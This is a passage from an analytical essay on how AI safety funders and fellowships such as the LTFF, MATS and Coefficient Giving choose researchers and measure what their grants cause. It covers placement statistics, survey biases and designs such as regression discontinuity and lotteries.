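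Others would go further and fund people rather than projects or organisations. The funder would judge someone's ability and past work, then let them decide what to do and whom to do it with. Supporters say that a person is easier to assess than an organisation, that less money goes on overheads, and that a few people do most of the valuable work. Researchers could drop a failing project or leave a bad employer without losing the money, which answers a sceptic who asked what this would change given that every individual has projects and most have collaborators. They could still join an institution, as some academics do with their own grants.

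In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun similarly complains that jobs and funding reward researchers for choosing unambitious problems. Yet he encourages new researchers to do narrow work, as long as they know why they are doing it. It would make sense for them to start with a supervised project of limited scope, then move to longer, freer support.

### Who should take which route?

For most newcomers to experimental research, a mentored fellowship is the best-supported choice. It provides computing power that a small grant can't, and an hour a week with a mentor might have saved Möhn years. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and MATS reports on its home page that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. But both programmes are highly selective, and many of the people they accept would have done well elsewhere, so these figures do not show that the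 same person would do worse with a grant.

A personal grant suits someone who has already done good work on a topic no employer hires for, or who needs funding for a few months between jobs. The evidence for this is mostly personal experience, and people whose grants went well have more reason to stay in the field and write about it. Two pieces of data came up in the dispute with the LTFF. One analyst had found, in a small sample, that the independent researchers the fund supported did better than the organisations it supported. Fast Grants, a programme of quick research grants, had also polled scientists, and almost 80% said they would change their work substantially if funders let them. A fund manager replied that those scientists depended on government grants with much tighter restrictions, so the poll is weak evidence about alignment. The analyst's comparison is more relevant, but the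 LTFF took special care in choosing which independent researchers to fund.

Independence from AI companies can also matter. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* lists counterbalancing these companies' influence as one reason to fund people outside them. A fellowship run by Anthropic can't serve that purpose, however good its mentors are.

Gleave made the strongest case for doctorates. He thought they teach research well, employers value them, and students can produce useful work along the way. He estimated that a student in a safety lab would save six months to a year of reading and thinking after graduation. A supervisor has a stake in the student's success, and the student learns to defend the work to people outside AI safety. This last benefit may be growing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which young researchers can train,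 get funding and publish entirely within it.

Gleave expected most talented doctoral students to find funding elsewhere, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately people whom other funders have refused. He believed that the LTFF's doctoral grants had mostly brought people into a programme sooner and had rarely changed their careers. Amon Elders, who ended up with five offers, was an exception because he was a foreign student in Britain after Brexit and so was ineligible for most other funding. These are one grantmaker's impressions, but the reasoning is sound. Another LTFF manager was more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, which takes up much less of a person's life if it goes wrong.

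A job is the easiest option to justify, since it offers colleagues, computing, benefits and often a visa. Its drawback is that the employer mostly decides what the researcher works on. One experienced forum participant argued that organisations get steadier results from the people they hire, but that the best work has come from individuals and teams of three or four, even though many people who work that way make no progress.

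## What became of the people who were funded?

Most grantees never write about how their grant went, so someone else has to find out. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers two of the fund's early rounds, from November 2018 and April 2019. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, mostly without contacting anyone, and graded the grant against expectations. By then, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

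| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Below hopes | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

On these grades, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants that had too little information, the rate is 11 of 17 (65%). Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40% without explaining the range. It fits a stricter count that includes only the grants that beat expectations, which were 6 of those 17 (35%). He found the rate disappointing at first, but added that it might be about right for a fund that expects many failures.

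The six grants Sempere could not judge were larger than the rest and received more than a third of the money. He at first took it as a bad sign when a search found nothing, but when he followed up some of the grants, he learned that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The 48% success rate is therefore probably too low, because it counts all six as failures. The 65% rate assumes that the six did as well as the others, and is probably too high, since people usually have more reason to publish a success. If all six had succeeded, the rate would be 74%.

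He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. They were worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money in the two rounds.

### What the grades measured

Sempere published only two of his evaluations, and neither concerns research. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere therefore graded the grant as better than expected, but he wrote that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

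The other example is a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga open until 2020, after which Kocherga covered its own costs. Sempere thought the case for the grant's impact was much the same as three years earlier and graded the grant "as successful as expected".

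Both grades describe how a project went, which is only weak evidence of its effect on catastrophic risk. Many grants in these rounds paid for things other than research, so none of the percentages is a success rate for independent researchers.

Sempere kept the other grades private because he thought a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one would be worse. He shared them with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. His reasons are good, but as a result nobody else can pick out the research grants or check his judgement. He does report that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do "seem to have done significantly better", a pattern that would help a funder. John Wentworth was one such applicant.

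The LTFF went on to make more than 820 grants, and Sempere graded about 3% of that number. There appears to be no comparable public review of its later grantees or of the academics who won money in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. The fund checked on grantees mostly when they sought renewal, so its managers were least likely to learn about people who had left the field.

### What share stays in the field?

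Fellowships have tracked many more people, and they report higher figures. In a 2025 advertisement for its ninth programme, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. The advertisement gives no sample or method. MATS repeated both figures in its advertisement for summer 2026, but applied them to alumni in general.

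Two people outside the programmes have examined such claims. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their figures. Chris Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* The table lists their findings alongside MATS's reports and BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which follows people who took an introductory course.

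| Programme | People covered | Share in AI safety | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | 78% | Survey in 2024 |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 36 | 61% full-time | MATS's retrospective |
| MATS, everyone before 2025 | Not stated | 80% | Recruitment post |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | 647 | About 80% | LinkedIn, judged by eye |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% | Recruitment posts |
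| Talos Fellowship | 83 | 70% | Donation appeal |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | About 340 | 37% | Online search and a survey |

The first row has the clearest method. MATS surveyed alumni of its programmes from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 46% replied. About 56 of the 72 respondents (78%) said they worked on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the share among non-respondents was probably lower than 78%. MATS also said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, since that information is usually public. The later 80% figure may come from that search, which would largely remove the problem of missing replies, but the recruitment posts don't mention the search.

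The 78% includes the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment or in control, which is work on keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. The other 29% were doing alignment research independently. The survey summary doesn't show who was paying them or how much of their time the work took. One respondent had found short-term grants too stressful. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that connections made at MATS had helped greatly.

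Few fellows had found a job soon after MATS's spring 2024 extension, according to its report. Of 36 fellows, about 12 were doing independent research, 8 were doing doctorates, 2 worked at technical safety organisations and 6 had no employment. The first three groups make up 61%, the same as the share MATS describes as working full-time on AI safety. Fellows still had to raise their own money for this extension. Someone who lives on an individual grant counts as working in AI safety, so grants raise the placement figure for as long as they last. A funder would learn more by checking a year after the money ran out.

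A newer survey is harder to use. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025 but gave no response rate. It warned that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound. A table of results by cohort covers 106 people, of whom about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models. For both figures to be right, at least 81 people would have to belong to both groups. In its written summary, however, MATS reports that 50–80% or more worked at an AI safety organisation. Its categories may overlap, or the table may contain a mistake, so neither column is a reliable guide to where alumni work.

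### Checks from outside

Clay's 80% is weaker support for MATS's figure than it seems. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and told a surprised reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and some were still doing a fellowship. He defended the high figure by pointing out that MATS had reported a similar one, but MATS supplied a third of his profiles, so the two figures are not fully independent.

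Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), doubts that the share across all such fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons it could be lower. MATS is prestigious, so its alumni may find jobs more easily than those of short or remote programmes. A fellowship that admits people with little commitment to the field may keep fewer of them in it, although it has more room to change what they do.

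BlueDot's method avoids two of these problems. It estimated from application forms that 18 people already worked on AI safety when it accepted them, and it later surveyed everyone who had taken the course and looked them up. It found that 123 were working roughly full-time in the field by 2024. Without the starting figure, those 18 would look like successes of the course. BlueDot credits the course with only 20 of the other 105 and says it helped the remaining 85 find good opportunities sooner. The 37% is weak evidence of whether BlueDot is better or worse than MATS, because MATS admits people at a later stage and after much tougher selection.

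BlueDot now uses a much less informative figure. According to Thomas-Walters, it says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define those roles or give the number of graduates. She also found that the LASR and Talos figures appeared only where the programmes were recruiting or asking for money. Even an honest organisation can produce a flattering number by choosing a convenient date or group of alumni.

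AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that commissioned an outside assessment, from the consultancy Arb Research, and published it in full. The main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, although a colleague had taken part in early editions. Arb found that some researchers seemed to become much more involved in AI safety after the camp. It warned, however, that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so some of them might have become more involved without it. That warning applies equally to MATS and BlueDot.

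In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the camp had ordered the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas richer programmes had little reason to order one. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times and never published the results. Those investigations may be better than anything in the table, but other donors and applicants deciding whether to give up a job can't learn from them.

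### Is a job in AI safety a success?

In placement figures, any job in the field counts as a good result, whatever the person does there. Three alumni covered by MATS's 2024 report said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two of them described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third described working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 people were at frontier labs but outside the safety teams.

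An outsider can't always tell the two kinds of work apart. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd goes further and says that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example is a training method that was meant to steer models towards what people want but also made them far more useful as products. If he is right, even an accurate count of people on safety teams doesn't show how much they reduce the risk.

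Publication counts are slightly more informative about the work itself, but programmes define publication broadly. In the spring 2024 extension, 75% of the fellows published a paper, forum post or set of code. Conferences accepted 57% of that output, so about 15 of the 36 fellows had a conference publication if each published one item. In the 2025 survey, 64% of the 106 people had published something since MATS and 33% had a paper at a leading conference. The rates are lowest for the most recent cohorts, who have had the least time to publish. These figures exclude unpublished work, such as a safety test that a company or government keeps private.

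Leaving the field can also be a useful result, although a placement rate counts it as a failure. A first grant is often a test of whether research suits someone. If they learn within six months that it doesn't, rather than after four years as Möhn did, the grant has partly succeeded. One MATS alumnus called the experience slightly negative because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, but added that this realisation might have been "for the better".

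### Following individual grantees

Marius Hobbhahn is the LTFF grantee whose success is easiest to see, since he founded Apollo Research within about a year of his 2022 grant. But he began preparing long before the LTFF funded him. According to the account Bergal published, someone handed him a book on the dangers of superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he then studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, the last specifically to prepare for work on AI safety. During MATS in early 2023, he decided that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he started Apollo. By 2025, MATS listed him as a mentor.

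Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. Coefficient Giving paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of study beforehand. She then went to Berkeley as an intern, where she helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well models resist prompts designed to get around their safety rules. She has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute for about two years, where she has helped test frontier models before release and now looks for signs of misalignment in them. A grant for a degree can therefore take several years to show results, and six months would have been too early to judge this one.

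Cecil Abungu's first grant from Coefficient, in early 2020, gave him a year to move from constitutional law into research on AI governance. A second, in late 2021, supported a doctorate at Cambridge. He also works at ILINA, a programme for African researchers that Coefficient funds. His career in the field has so far lasted about six years, and at least part of it still depends on Coefficient. In the worked comparison above, this continuing cost counts against funding newcomers.

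Some of a grantee's achievements would not appear in any record of their own career. Wentworth remained independent after his 2021 grant, so a placement rate would record no change for him. But he mentored Kidd in the MATS pilot programme. Kidd, whom two research organisations had turned down, sent the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, joined the team and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

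Coefficient chose the four recipients on its page, so their histories, like Bergal's examples, don't show how common such careers are. If only 5 in every 100 career grants turned out as well as Souly's, a funder that had made 100 could still find four to feature. Coefficient's career surveys have the same limitation. The 329 people in the 2023 survey already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so a grantee who had gone back to ordinary software engineering probably wouldn't have been sent the survey.

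Several programmes can also claim the same success. The LTFF and MATS both supported Hobbhahn before he founded Apollo. An Apollo employee, commenting on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, wrote that the camp had brought them into the field and that several colleagues were alumni too. The same person noticed that the post's list of grants left out LTFF money for a project begun at the camp, and the post's author admitted missing it. Such overlap is common. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the successes each programme reports would count some of them two or three times.

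Failures are much harder to find. Möhn's four years of trying are public only because he wrote about them, and no funder appears to have published a profile of a grantee who later left the field.

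## How can a funder tell what its grants caused?

Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for AI safety work for years when the LTFF gave him a grant in 2022. His preparation made him a good person to fund, but it also meant he was fairly likely to enter the field without the grant. Funders look for ability and commitment, and people with plenty of both are the most likely to enter the field without funding.

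Suppose a fund pays 100 people, and two years later 80 of them work on catastrophic AI risk. If 65 of them would have done so without the grants, the fund added 15 people to the field. If 78 would have, it added two. The placement rate is 80% in both cases, so a donor can't use it to tell a very good fund from a nearly useless one. The donor needs to know the fund's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grants.

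### Asking people what influenced them

Coefficient Giving has run two large surveys on this question, both covering more than AI safety. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first, from late 2020. The funder invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, and 217 took part. The second, in 2023, covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so.

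The 2023 survey asked people to name the four things that had mattered most to their career path. They had no list to choose from, and some answered "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | People who named it (of 329) | Share |
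|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FTX's philanthropic arm | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |

Personal grants barely appear in the published list. The LTFF isn't on it, and the smallest entries have five mentions each. Some people who named Open Philanthropy or FTX may have meant a grant, but the list doesn't show how many.

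The absence of grants from the survey's list is poor evidence that they matter little, because the survey was unlikely to detect their influence. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the LTFF made only 34 grants in the second half of 2021. Even if 30 of the 329 respondents had held a personal grant and three of those 30 had ranked it among their top four influences, grants would not have made the list. The same applies to MATS, which was less than two years old at the time.

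Grants also tend to come late in a person's path into the field. People who apply for money to study AI safety already know the field exists and want to join it, often because of a university group or a book. If asked about the main influences on their career, they may well name the group or the book rather than the grant, even if they could not have afforded to leave their job without it. Hobbhahn described five influences to Bergal, including his personal grants, so he would have had to leave one out to answer the survey. None of the other eight people whose histories she published mentioned a personal grant.

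### How much weight can the surveys bear?

The 60% is the share of people who named at least one funded programme when they could name up to four influences, so it doesn't measure how much of the credit belongs to those programmes. If everyone gave four answers and each of the 60% named only one funded programme, those programmes would account for 15% of all answers. The true share is probably higher, since some people must have named two, but it could still be far below 60%. When the funder asked a similar question in 2020, about half of the 867 answers had no clear connection to effective altruism or related communities.

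A larger problem is that both surveys left out most of the people for whom the programmes had failed. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data are mainly about success stories and include very little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who never started. The 82 people who named a university group in 2023 might have come from groups that lead one member in ten into the field, or one in a thousand, and the survey results would be the same in either case.

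The choice of respondents probably also raised the 60%. Coefficient found some of them through organisations that do capacity-building, and those organisations are more likely to know people they have helped. Bergal warns about this, and also that respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. She says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

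The 2020 survey shows how strongly such prompting can affect answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, writings and discussion forums had helped them, but 13th or 15th, depending on the measure, when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey and could see their names, and some may have given it credit for other groups that it funded. The survey team recommended mostly ignoring its high rank. The 60% comes from a question without a list, which is better, but who was asking may still have affected the answers.

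People are also inconsistent about their own histories. In a sample of 50 respondents from 2020, about a fifth named an organisation, a piece of writing or a forum as one of their main influences, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. They gave both answers in the same long questionnaire, so the answers were only hours or days apart. Their memories of what changed their minds several years earlier are unlikely to be more reliable.

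Even if people remembered perfectly what influenced them, a funder could not use their answers alone to divide the credit between programmes. In a 2022 survey of its users, 80,000 Hours found that 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans, though only 7% called it the most influential. Suppose a student attends a university group and later reads 80,000 Hours, and either would have been enough to bring her into the field. Removing just one would change nothing, so neither had any counterfactual impact on its own, but she would report both as influences. If she needed both, each programme can truthfully say that she would not have entered without it, and adding up their claims counts her career twice. Apollo Research may be an example of this, since Hobbhahn credits both MATS and the philanthropists who supplied Apollo's starting capital.

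People who cite the result tend to leave out its caveats. 80,000 Hours cites the survey in its guide as evidence that fieldbuilding works, and says that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice. The guide's main text doesn't mention how Coefficient chose the people it surveyed.

The surveys are better at comparing influences than at measuring their absolute effects, because many of the biases above affect all the items and so distort a ranking less than an absolute figure. Before the 2020 survey, Rose and his colleagues would have thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done more than 100 times as much for their respondents as the rest. The answers pointed to a much flatter distribution, in which the best of the 34 items scored about 40 times as high as the worst. But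 the ranking doesn't account for cost, which differs greatly between a volunteer-run university group and a $40,000 stipend.

### Asking people what they would have done

A more direct method is to ask people what would have happened without the programme. MATS asked alumni about their publications in its 2024 survey, and Ryan Kidd quoted the results in a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In addition, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

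The 78% combines "possibly" and "probably," which are very different answers. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means 75%, then MATS caused roughly between a quarter and three-fifths of the respondents' publications, depending on how many people chose each word. Asking for a percentage would have avoided this ambiguity, though the percentage would still have been a guess.

Estimates of a grant's effect are most useful when they distinguish between work the grant created and work it sped up. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research organisation Timaeus, thought something like its research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but more than a year later. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might value that speed-up almost as highly as a new agenda. Kidd says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and he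 doesn't expect every placement to depend on the programme. Asking only whether someone would have entered the field anyway would therefore miss much of the programme's purpose.

MATS has also asked fellows how they might otherwise have spent their time. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives these answers, and fellows could choose more than one:

| What fellows might have done that winter | Share |
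|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Classes | 13% |

Between 24% and 37% of the fellows therefore thought they might have done alignment research anyway. Many of them would have needed funding, quite possibly from the LTFF. If so, a fellow without a place funded by one philanthropist would have had a personal grant funded by another, and neither funder could take full credit for that fellow's career.

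According to Laura Thomas-Walters, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. She warns that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it changes them, since anyone willing to do a research fellowship unpaid would probably have found a way into the field anyway. That is plausible, although such a person might still have needed the mentor. The same answer from someone who received a personal grant would be much stronger evidence that the funding made little difference, because money is nearly all a personal grant provides. Funders could ask grantees for the smallest amount that would have let them do the work.

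Funders should not expect entirely candid answers when they ask grantees what a grant changed. A grantee who hopes for a renewal has a reason to say that the first grant was essential, and a grateful one may believe it. Grantees also can't observe what would have happened without the grant. Someone who was considering a job at a technology company in 2023 might have taken it and stayed, or might have left after a year to work on AI safety.

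### The person and the job

Even if a funder knew exactly how a grant changed someone's career, it would still need to know whom the employer would have hired otherwise. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Suppose a fellowship helps someone beat a slightly weaker candidate for a post at a safety organisation. The organisation gains only the difference between the two candidates, even though the fellow's career has changed completely.

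Some evidence suggests that training programmes help participants partly by making them more competitive applicants. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a researcher more useful wherever they work. A reference or a line on a CV partly helps one applicant get ahead of another, although it also helps employers find the right person.

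None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone else. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which wrote that in 15 cases its headhunting ended with an organisation hiring someone it wasn't otherwise considering. That doesn't show how good the next candidate was.

Independent researchers don't take a vacancy from anyone, but they do use money that could have gone to another applicant. If a fund had to turn down someone almost as promising, the grant's impact is the difference between funding the two of them, which may be small. If the money would otherwise have gone unspent, the impact is much larger.

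### Comparing people on either side of the bar

Comparing grantees with rejected applicants gives a funder better evidence than anyone's memory. Both groups wanted the same thing at the same time, and applicants who just missed the bar should resemble those who just cleared it. If their careers later differ sharply, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. They plot an outcome against the selection score and look for a sudden jump at the cutoff.

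Here is an invented example, in which the outcome is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision:

| | Funded | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Applicants just above or below the bar | 66% | 58% | 8 points |

Most of the 40-point gap arises because stronger applicants do better with or without a grant. The 8 points are a much fairer estimate of a grant's effect. They apply only to applicants near the bar, but those are the people who receive marginal grants. The estimate doesn't measure the effect on applicants who scored far above the bar.

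The method depends on scores that are too imprecise to separate close candidates. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. Between the initial and later ratings, the average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. If these changes were random and independent, someone who started one point behind another person would finish ahead about 30% of the time. The two strongest performers had at first looked "somewhat above average" and "below average". One person made these ratings in retrospect, so they are only suggestive. Weronika Żurek also reports, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance.

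No AI safety programme appears to have published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found no comparison groups, follow-up of rejected applicants, matched controls or randomisation at any of them. She searched with the help of AI and checked every figure against the live page. Her audit didn't cover funds that pay individuals directly, but the LTFF and Coefficient don't seem to have published a comparison either. She notes that Kairos had just raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

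The closest study she found in effective altruism was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh of people who attended EAGx conferences. They compared how attendees and other people changed over the same period, which removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups. It doesn't rule out that people attend just when they are already becoming more involved. The conferences had an admissions process, but Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't use it to identify applicants who were narrowly rejected.

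### Would there be enough people?

The main technical difficulty is small sample sizes. In the earlier worked comparison, the choice between funding newcomers and established researchers could depend on whether a grant raised someone's chance of being in the field by 5, 11 or 22 percentage points. The table shows how many people a fund would need in each group, with and without grants, to have an 80% chance of detecting each effect. The calculation uses the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and assumes that half of the people without grants enter the field anyway and that the two groups are otherwise alike.

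| True effect of the grant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 22 points | about 76 |
| 11 points | about 320 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

A regression discontinuity usually needs several times as many, because it also has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score. A single fund could therefore detect a large effect but probably not a small one. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programmes or, if that isn't possible, comparing near-misses with the people just above them.

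MATS shows the practical difficulties. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. After an initial screen, MATS scored applicants with the help of a language model, and the top 600 or so applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. About 120 received offers. This design could compare applicants just above and below the cutoff at 600, but clearing it only gave people a chance of a place. If one in ten of those just above it got in, and a place raised their chance of joining the field by 20 percentage points, the share joining the field would differ by only 2 percentage points between the two groups.

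The mentors' rankings would work better. With about 100 mentors, MATS could compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked applicant that mentor turned down, giving up to 100 pairs per cohort. MATS would have to account for applicants who were turned down by one mentor but found a place with another.

The LTFF may have accidentally created a useful comparison when a shortage of money led it to raise its cutoff score for grants. An applicant who scored 2.3 could get a grant in early 2022 but not a year later, so people with the same score could be compared across years. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund accepted 141 applications and, judging by its acceptance rate, rejected about 450 others after a full evaluation. Managers scored most carefully near the cutoff, where the comparison needs accuracy. It would still be imperfect, because far more people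 were interested in AI safety in 2023 and other funders were also short of money.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the bar in the same month would avoid that problem, but the way the LTFF made grants would cause others. Managers knew where the bar was, so one who strongly favoured an applicant could raise the applicant's score just enough to clear it. They also fairly regularly offered smaller grants to people just below the bar, so some applicants who appear to have narrowly missed out did receive funding.

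None of this needs to be expensive. Most of the outcomes are public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. One commenter on the audit proposed paying each rejected applicant $50 to answer a short survey. Paying 640 people, enough for two groups of 320, would cost $32,000, less than the LTFF's average grant in 2023–24. Privacy needs more care, because people supplied their details only to apply for a place. Thomas-Walters says a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use those details in a study, and should remove names before the analysis.

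Another commenter worried that a programme could analyse its results privately and publish them only if they looked good. A programme could prevent this by announcing the outcome it would measure and its method before looking at the data, or by giving the data to an outsider. None of the 17 programmes had specified in advance how it would measure the results of a cohort.

### Drawing lots

A lottery removes most of the remaining doubt about what the grants caused. The funder decides which applicants are good enough, then picks among them at random when it can't afford them all. The grant is then the only systematic difference between those who get the money and the rest. The funder can still fund outstanding applicants without a lottery and use one only where its evaluators disagree or can't decide.

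A commenter suggested that MATS try a lottery for one round. MATS replied that the data could be useful but wouldn't justify the harm, because there may be only a few years until AI matches human abilities, every cohort counts, and slightly worse fellows could greatly reduce the programme's impact. This objection is strongest against a lottery for all the places. Suppose MATS instead filled 90 of its 120 places as usual and drew lots for the last 30 among 60 candidates it found hard to separate. It would lose little, because its choice among them would have been close to a guess anyway. But after four cohorts it would have only 120 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 18 percentage points. With two years of cohorts and 18 months of follow-up, a study that began in 2027 would have results in 2030.

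For anyone who takes short timelines seriously, that delay is a stronger objection than the cost. It is also a reason to study past applicants, whose careers have already had time to develop. The programmes have these applicants' scores on file and could have results within months.

Lotteries would suit some funders badly. Coefficient intends to give a career grant to everyone who meets its standard, so a lottery would force it to turn away people it wants to fund. It could instead randomise the type of support. One suggestion in the discussion of the audit was to assign applicants at random to different programmes and compare their progress. A funder could likewise randomly assign applicants to a personal grant or a fellowship place, if they would be happy with either. This would compare the two routes much better than personal accounts can, though it would not measure the effect of having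 no support.

### What science funding can teach

Economists and sociologists have applied these methods to ordinary science for years. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied successful and unsuccessful applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that winning a standard research grant led to only a small increase in publications over the next five years. One explanation is that good researchers who lose one grant find money elsewhere. In a companion study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, the increase was larger relative to what the researchers would otherwise have published.

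In 2019, someone the LTFF turned down had few other places to apply, so a grant could well have decided whether the work happened. In 2026, the same person can apply to Manifund, BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and dozens of fellowships. As the number of funders grows, comparing grantees with rejected applicants would therefore tend to show a smaller effect for each funder. That figure is the right one for a single donor deciding where to give, but it would badly understate the funders' combined effect, because the rejected applicants would be supported by other funders' grants. The larger effect on postdocs gives some support to funding people early in their careers, but these fellows already had doctorates and worked in established laboratories.

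Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) studied early-career grants in the Netherlands, and Thomas-Walters proposes their study as a model. Researchers who narrowly won a grant had nearly identical review scores to those who narrowly lost, but received much more funding over the following years, partly because the losers applied less often for other grants.

A first grant from the LTFF or Coefficient could easily have the same effect, since later funders and employers see it on a CV. A grant can also encourage people, as it did Hobbhahn, and a rejection may discourage them just as much. Comparing winners with near-misses would then measure the benefit of a grant plus the harm of a rejection, and so exaggerate what the grant achieved. Later grants are also a poor measure of success, because applicants may win them only because the first funder approved of them.

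Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) had no cutoff to use, so they compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funded people for several years, gave them wide freedom and tolerated some early failure, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more closely defined projects. The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new subjects. Matching is weaker than a near-miss comparison because it can only balance what appears in the record. If the institute's judges noticed promise that a publication list doesn't show, the scientists they chose might have outperformed the NIH group under any system.

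The study offers some support for Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's proposal to fund unconventional alignment researchers for at least two years without asking for quick results. It offers little support for the usual personal grant. A six-month stipend lets researchers choose their topic, but they soon have to show results to get another. The scientists in the study were also far more experienced than most applicants to the LTFF.

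Citations and publications are less useful measures in AI safety, because they miss private work and a highly cited paper may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. Full-time work in the field after 18 months is easier to observe and closer to what a career-transition grant is meant to change. Coefficient has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how the programmes it funds track their outcomes. It could start by requiring each programme to keep its selection scores and ask every applicant for permission to follow up, which would cost little.

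## Can the value of a talent programme be put into one number?

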